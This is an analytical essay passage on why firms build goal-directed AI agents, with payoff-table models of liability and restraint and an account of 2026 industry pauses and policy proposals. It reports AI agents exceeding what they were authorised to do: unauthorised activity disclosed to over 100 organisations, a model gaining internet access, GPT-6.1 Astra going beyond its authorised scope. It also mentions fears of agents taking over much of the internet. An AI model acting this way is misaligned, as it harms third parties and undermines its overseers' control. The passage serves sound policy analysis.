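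### What buyers want

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains this trend by arguing that making AIs agentic makes business sense and that users want it. The benefit also grows as the AI improves. Suppose a coding model takes nine minutes to write a change and an employee takes one minute to approve it. Removing the employee saves a tenth of the time. If the model becomes nine times faster, each step takes one minute, and removing the employee doubles the speed.

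The employee may also become less useful as a check. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people played with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves. By about 2007, he writes, players increasingly lost because of human mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong square.

Unlike a chess program, which is confined to the exact rules of the game, an agent that works on the internet can do things its owner never wanted. A shop that wants automatic refunds, for example, doesn't want an agent that hacks into a bank to speed them up. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by October 2026 OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

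Buyers therefore want autonomy, but not necessarily an AI with goals of its own. The shop wants each complaint resolved and has no use for an agent that cares what happens to itself next year. A predictor that runs in a loop with tools, with the goal written in the program, might be enough for the shop. Demand for longer-lasting goals is more likely to come from someone who wants an AI to run a whole business, because that requires sacrifices this month for results next year.

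### A game between two firms

The third premise can hold even if every developer would prefer a world without agents. Suppose two firms each decide whether to build agents or stay restrained, and they earn these amounts in a year, with firm A's earnings first:

| | Firm B stays restrained | Firm B builds agents |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A stays restrained | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
| Firm A builds agents | 8, 2 | 4, 4 |

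If firm B holds back, firm A earns 8 by building agents and 5 by holding back. If firm B builds agents, firm A earns 4 by doing the same and 2 by holding back. Building agents is better for firm A in both cases, and the same is true for firm B. So both build agents and earn 4 each after paying for accidents, although each would have earned 5 if both had held back.

Now suppose each firm that builds agents has to pay a liability charge of 4:

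| | Firm B stays restrained | Firm B builds agents |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A stays restrained | 5, 5 | 2, 4 |
| Firm A builds agents | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

Firm A now does better by not building agents, whatever firm B does, because it gets 5 instead of 4 in one case and 2 instead of 0 in the other. Neither firm builds agents, so neither pays the charge.

Only a charge above 3 makes holding back the better choice whatever the other firm does. With a charge of 2.5, a firm that builds agents alone earns 5.5, more than the 5 it would earn if neither firm built them. If both build them, each earns 1.5, less than the 2 it would get by holding back. Each firm therefore does better by doing the opposite of the other, and probably only one will build agents. If courts find a firm liable only half the time, the payment has to be above 6 to have the same effect as a charge above 3.

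Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a weaker rule than this. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he writes that AI companies should pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care. A careful agent builder would then owe nothing after an accident, whereas the charge in the example applies to every builder. Amodei also thinks liability can't ensure safety by itself, and Mowshowitz agrees. One reason is that a company can't pay more than it has. Amodei fears that misbehaving agents could soon cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026.

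Firms that compete for many years may hold back without a charge. Suppose each restrains itself as long as the other does, and builds agents for good once it discovers that the other has started. Let gamma be 0.8, which corresponds to a 20 per cent chance each year that the competition ends:

- Permanent restraint is worth 5 / (1 − 0.8) = 25.
- Building agents and getting caught after one year is worth 8 + 0.8 × 4 / (1 − 0.8) = 24.
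- Building agents and getting caught after two years is worth 8 + 0.8 × 8 + 0.64 × 4 / (1 − 0.8) = 27.2.

Restraint is in a firm's interest if rivals would discover cheating within a year, but not if they would take two. It is also harder to sustain if the firms expect the race to end soon. With gamma below 0.75, restraint isn't in a firm's interest even if rivals would discover cheating after one year. A company that thinks an AI will soon build its own successor may well expect the winner to be decided within two or three years.

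Amodei believes firms can also change the rewards by competing for a good reputation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies usually then become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". In the example, a reputation worth more than 3 a year to a restrained firm would have the same effect as the charge. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic pursues this strategy by racing towards superintelligence, which leads others to race too.

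### The slowdowns of 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Thinking Machines, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Their statement describes each company and country as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, which is almost word for word the third premise.

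Companies did slow down on their own over the next few months, but only briefly. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI also moved resources to safety. On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

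Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face agents had behaved like a fanatical collective. He wrote that agents with the same aims and greater abilities might take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He saw little use for a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous agents, but he now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

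He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's. He also proposed that democratic governments and their companies coordinate the pace, then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to having the evaluators. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that day.

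Also in September, a research model at OpenAI gained limited internet access through a configuration error. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning on 1 October but barred frontier models from the internet during training. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the company also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised.

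On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He called this "very substantial" among companies that are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, and is moving more than 100 others.

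OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours later. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They say the September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

These cases show that a leading company can hold back alone for a few weeks and survive. They don't show whether it could do so for years or give up agents altogether. In each case, the company paused work that it intended to resume.

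### Why the companies keep going

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic had concluded that it shouldn't promise to stop alone, which is how a firm in the two-firm example reasons. Seven months later, it is the company that argues most openly for a slower pace.

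AI companies also kept releasing models. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, lists the release of Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay and of two more Anthropic models on 9 November. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but it had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 by late November, as Mowshowitz notes.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much a delay hurts a company, or even whether it happened. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining. In the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement would carry legal risk, Anthropic told investors about a delay of more than a month. It also warned them that safety work could slow it down relative to competitors. OpenAI has the same difficulty with its rivals, and says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether they follow comparable standards.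 In the repeated game, firms in this position might take two years to discover cheating. Evaluators inside each company would shorten that time.

If AI companies agreed to slow down together, a court might treat them as a cartel. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, opposes slowing down.

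Donald Trump has also refused to order a slowdown. In late September, the Associated Press reported his promise never to "stifle" AI (*Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026), and he said the same week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary. Lotz expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon and reports growing calls for restrictions.

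Liability charges wouldn't work in the same game between countries, because no court can impose them on both. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier", Part 2*, Lifland (2026) replies on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that. Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

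### Which restraints apply to goal-directed training

Most of these measures slow AI in general. Only a few concern the stage of training that rewards a model for reaching outcomes:

| Measure | What it limits | Aimed at goal-directed training? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Reinforcement learning for models due for release | Yes, for two weeks |
| Anthropic's August pause | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Yes, for several weeks |
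| OpenAI's September pause | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Only as part of a general stop |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Release of one model | No, though the reason was how it pursued its tasks |
| Anthropic's delay until January | Pretraining | No |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Use of new models to improve later ones | No |
| OpenAI's proposed thresholds | How well a model predicts text, among other measures | No |

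A general slowdown doesn't help goal-free AI compete. If a rule took 1 point from both firms in the example, whatever they built, a firm that built agents alone would earn 7, compared with 4 each if neither firm built them, and each firm would still do better by building agents, whatever the other did. The liability charge works because only agent builders pay it. Amodei's proposed law would make safety requirements depend on a model's capabilities, so a very capable Scientist AI might face the same requirements as an equally capable agent.

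OpenAI's thresholds could even favour agents. The company wants to base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which it calls its closest approximation to a model's IQ. Perplexity is

exp(L / n)

where L is the prediction loss on a text and n is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Reinforcement learning can make a model a far more effective agent without lowering this number. A company that had reached the limit could still improve its products by training the same pretrained model harder on outcomes, which is the part of training most likely to give it goals.

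OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other evaluations, and it wants progress past the first threshold to depend on whether people can monitor the model. That requirement might limit reinforcement learning that makes a model's reasoning harder to read. UA.News also reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has acknowledged that perplexity figures are hard to compare because laboratories calculate them differently.

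Several of the proposed rules fit experiential agents badly. According to Mynavi News, Amodei's plan would legally require a company to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The plan also includes risk assessments when training starts and when a company first uses a model internally. These rules suit a model whose training ends, but an agent that learns throughout its life might become dangerous long after its last assessment. The rules would also cover only companies at or near the frontier, so a small laboratory such as Oak Lab might escape them until its agents were already very capable. Evaluators working inside a company could test an agent repeatedly as it learned, but the law would have to let them stop its learning as well as its release.
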